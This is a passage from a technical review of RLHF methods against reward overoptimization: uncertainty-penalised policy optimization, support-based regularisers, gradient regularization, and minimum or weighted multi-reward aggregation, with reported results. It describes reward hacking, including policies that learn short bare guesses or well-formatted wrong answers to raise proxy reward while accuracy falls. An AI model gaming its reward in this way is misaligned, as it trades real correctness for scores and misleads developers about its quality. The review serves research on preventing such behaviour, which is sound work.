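Eisenstein and colleagues recommended uncertainty estimates that grow with distance from the training comparisons. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) compute such an estimate from one reward model.

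Let e be the list of features that the reward model's scoring head weights and adds up to score a reply, and let M = cI + Σ e eᵀ, where the sum runs over all replies in the comparison data and cI is a small term that keeps M invertible. The uncertainty of a new reply is

U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b depends on the data and on how much confidence the developer wants.

Suppose there are only two features, and M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means the comparisons contain far more evidence about the first feature. A reply with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b. Doubling a feature doubles the uncertainty it contributes, even if the members of an ensemble agree closely about the score.

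The theorem behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network. The formula also takes the features as given. If the network represents a strange reply with familiar features, the estimated uncertainty stays low and the error goes unnoticed.

In simulations with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed the gap less closely, especially on summaries, and using five models instead of three did not help.

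Zhang and colleagues train the policy against the worst set of scoring weights that is plausible given the comparisons, and keep the KL penalty. A minimum-reward ensemble takes the lowest score for each reply separately, whereas this method uses one set of weights for all replies. Suppose a policy gives two replies equally often, and one reward function scores them 2 and 0 while another scores them 0 and 2. Taking the minimum for each reply gives an average of 0, but applying either function to both replies gives an average of 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is less pessimistic than penalizing each reply's uncertainty separately.

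They reduce the pessimism further by scoring the policy relative to a set of acceptable reference replies. If g is the difference between the average features of the policy's replies and those of the reference replies, the worst case lowers the objective by

b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

Like the KL penalty, this term penalizes distance, but only lightly in directions that the comparisons cover well. Because it uses averages, deviations in opposite directions cancel, so a policy could learn two kinds of unusual reply and still keep g at zero.

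The next table shows how the resulting policy performed with reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 and human labellers judged the replies together, because GPT-4's judgments depended too much on the order of the replies.

| Opponent | Chat: wins | Chat: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 31.0% | 20.0% | 75% | 18% |
| PPO with reference replies | 35.5% | 25.0% | 55% | 39% |
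| Three 3-billion-parameter models, uncertainty penalty | 43.0% | 30.5% | 77% | 20% |
| Five LoRA members, uncertainty penalty | 65.5% | 19.0% | 84% | 16% |

Much of the method's advantage on summaries came from the reference replies. When PPO used them too, the method's lead fell from 57 percentage points to 16. The ensembles in the table did not use reference replies.

A fairer comparison uses the same kind of penalty on both sides and varies the source of the uncertainty estimate. Against the ensemble of three, the single-model estimate then won 39.5% of chat comparisons and lost 31.0%, and on summaries it won 64% and lost 26%. However, the single reward model had 7 billion parameters and each ensemble member only 3 billion, to keep the total sizes similar. The result therefore partly reflects whether one good model or several weaker ones work better at a similar total size.

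None of these baselines used the minimum reward, so the study doesn't show whether single-model uncertainty beats the combined defence. It does cast doubt on LoRA ensembles, which lost by the widest margin, although Zhai and colleagues had found that a LoRA ensemble improved on ordinary RLHF. The two papers used different models and settings, and neither is conclusive.

A developer could also train the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it gives low scores to doubtful replies without a separate uncertainty estimate. Scoring would need no extra computation, but the developer would still need a way to identify doubtful replies during training.

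### Changing what the penalty measures

Dai and colleagues designed a regulariser that measures distance from the reward model's training comparisons instead of distance from the reference policy.

In this method, the reward model keeps its original language-model head alongside the scoring head, and learns to predict both the next token in the comparison data and which reply people preferred. PPO also estimates how much reward will follow from each token. If the language-model head gives a token almost no probability, the method sets that estimate to the lowest possible value, and it leaves the estimates for other tokens unchanged. An ensemble can only lower the reward for a whole reply, whereas this method identifies where the reply departs from the data. The extra head adds almost no computation to the reward model.

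Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their method, each round of training improves the policy's reward model score until it is the highest possible using only supported tokens. If labellers favoured long summaries, a long summary made of familiar words is still fully supported, so the method does not correct its score. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model.

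In the gold-model simulations, the method achieved the highest gold reward at all three proxy sizes. Gold reward also kept rising at KL distances where runs with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to overoptimise. This is good evidence that, at least with these models, the reward model can be trusted over a larger region than the one near the reference policy.

Another baseline, constrained PPO, holds the proxy reward near a threshold, estimated from earlier runs, beyond which it stops being useful. The proxy reward stayed near this threshold while the gold reward continued to change, so the proxy reward alone was not enough to tell when exploitation had begun.

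The experiment's minimum-reward ensembles apparently ran without a KL penalty, so it does not show an advantage over the combined defence. The method could also be too strict, because an excellent reply may contain a token that the comparison data make very unlikely, and the method would treat that token like one in an exploit. Dai and colleagues add that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported replies.

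In February 2026, Ackermann and colleagues proposed another change to the regulariser, called gradient regularization. It penalises the size of the training gradient, which favours policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. The penalty regularises the course of training as well as the final policy, and the experiment with resets of the reference policy suggests that the course matters. A gradient penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, and a developer could in principle add it to an ensemble.

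### Taking the minimum over different criteria

Developers often score replies on several criteria, such as helpfulness and safety, and could use the lowest score as the reward. This differs from a minimum-reward ensemble, whose members all estimate the same quantity, so at least one must be wrong when they disagree. If a reply gets 3 points for helpfulness and −1 for safety, both scores may be right. Developers who take the minimum are then deciding that a reply is only as good as its worst quality, and that a point of helpfulness is worth the same as a point of safety.

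*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of minimum on mathematics problems. One reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other was 1 for a reply under 200 tokens. In separate runs, it was instead 1 for a negative final answer, to imitate a flaw in an automatic grader. The table shows the chance that at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Model and second criterion | Before training | Correctness only | Minimum | Gated reward |
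| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, short reply | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B, short reply | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

The minimum gives a reward only when a reply meets both criteria, so a correct solution of 300 tokens gets no more reward than a wrong one. In the runs that rewarded short replies, both policies learned to write bare guesses about nine tokens long. The smaller model guessed correctly about one time in eight, and the larger about one time in five. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer, so in those runs the minimum could reward correct work on very few problems.

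Li and colleagues also prove a result about rules that treat two criteria alike and give some credit for meeting either one. In a simplified model of training, such rules always lead the policy to the criterion that is easier to meet. The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, which gives no credit for meeting only one criterion. But in the same model, the minimum doesn't favor correctness either, because a policy that aims at the easy criterion meets both as often as one that aims at the hard criterion.

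Their alternative, the gated reward in the table, gives priority to correctness. A wrong answer gets no points, a correct one gets half a point, and a correct one that also meets the second criterion gets a full point. When the second criterion was a short reply, the gated reward reduced the average length by 33% for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one, but it also lowered the success rate by three to five percentage points.

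To decide which criterion to prioritize, Li and colleagues train briefly on each one alone and measure the per-token KL divergence from the starting policy. They choose the criterion that moves the policy least, because exploits tend to be replies that the original policy would almost never produce. On mathematics, the other criteria moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did. Li and colleagues thus use KL divergence to test the reward rather than to penalize the policy. They caution that a small movement does not guarantee that a criterion matches what people want.

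Weighted sums can fail in a similar way. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the sum of rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because the policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

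They changed the weights during training, giving more to criteria whose scores were low, unstable or no longer improving. Across three sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was right 55.9% of the time before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% with the changing weights. The changing weights led to lower format and length scores than fixed weights did, partly because hard problems needed longer solutions. A simpler rule that only raised the weight of low-scoring criteria reached 43.5%. Of their baselines, this rule is the closest to taking a minimum, though it uses average scores rather than the scores of each reply.

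With learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence as rewards, the same method raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's overall score only from 78.9 to 79.5 out of 100. The three scores mostly rose together, so there was little imbalance to correct. The same reward model supplied the training rewards and the final grades, so this test could not have detected exploitation of that model.

These failures are not a reason to avoid taking the minimum over several estimates of the same quantity. A developer could take the lowest of several safety estimates and the lowest of several helpfulness estimates, then combine the two with a rule that reflects the developer's priorities. Neither paper tests this.

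### Reported use

Dai and colleagues describe the use of KL penalties in RLHF as widespread, and Zhai and colleagues call it common. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at ByteDance, argue that keeping several reward models in memory, as ensembles require, is impractical for large models in real applications. They were proposing an alternative that uses fewer resources, so their argument is better evidence of a real obstacle than of what other developers do.

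Yuan and colleagues describe fixed weights as common practice for combining rewards that measure different criteria. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at Amazon, list weighted sums, constraints and separate normalisation of each reward, which developers tune for each project. Neither group lists taking the minimum as common practice.

These are all researchers' descriptions of their field, and none documents how a particular deployed model was trained. Developers' own technical reports from 2025 and 2026 were not checked for this report, so it remains unclear whether any deployed system uses a minimum-reward ensemble or has dropped the KL penalty.
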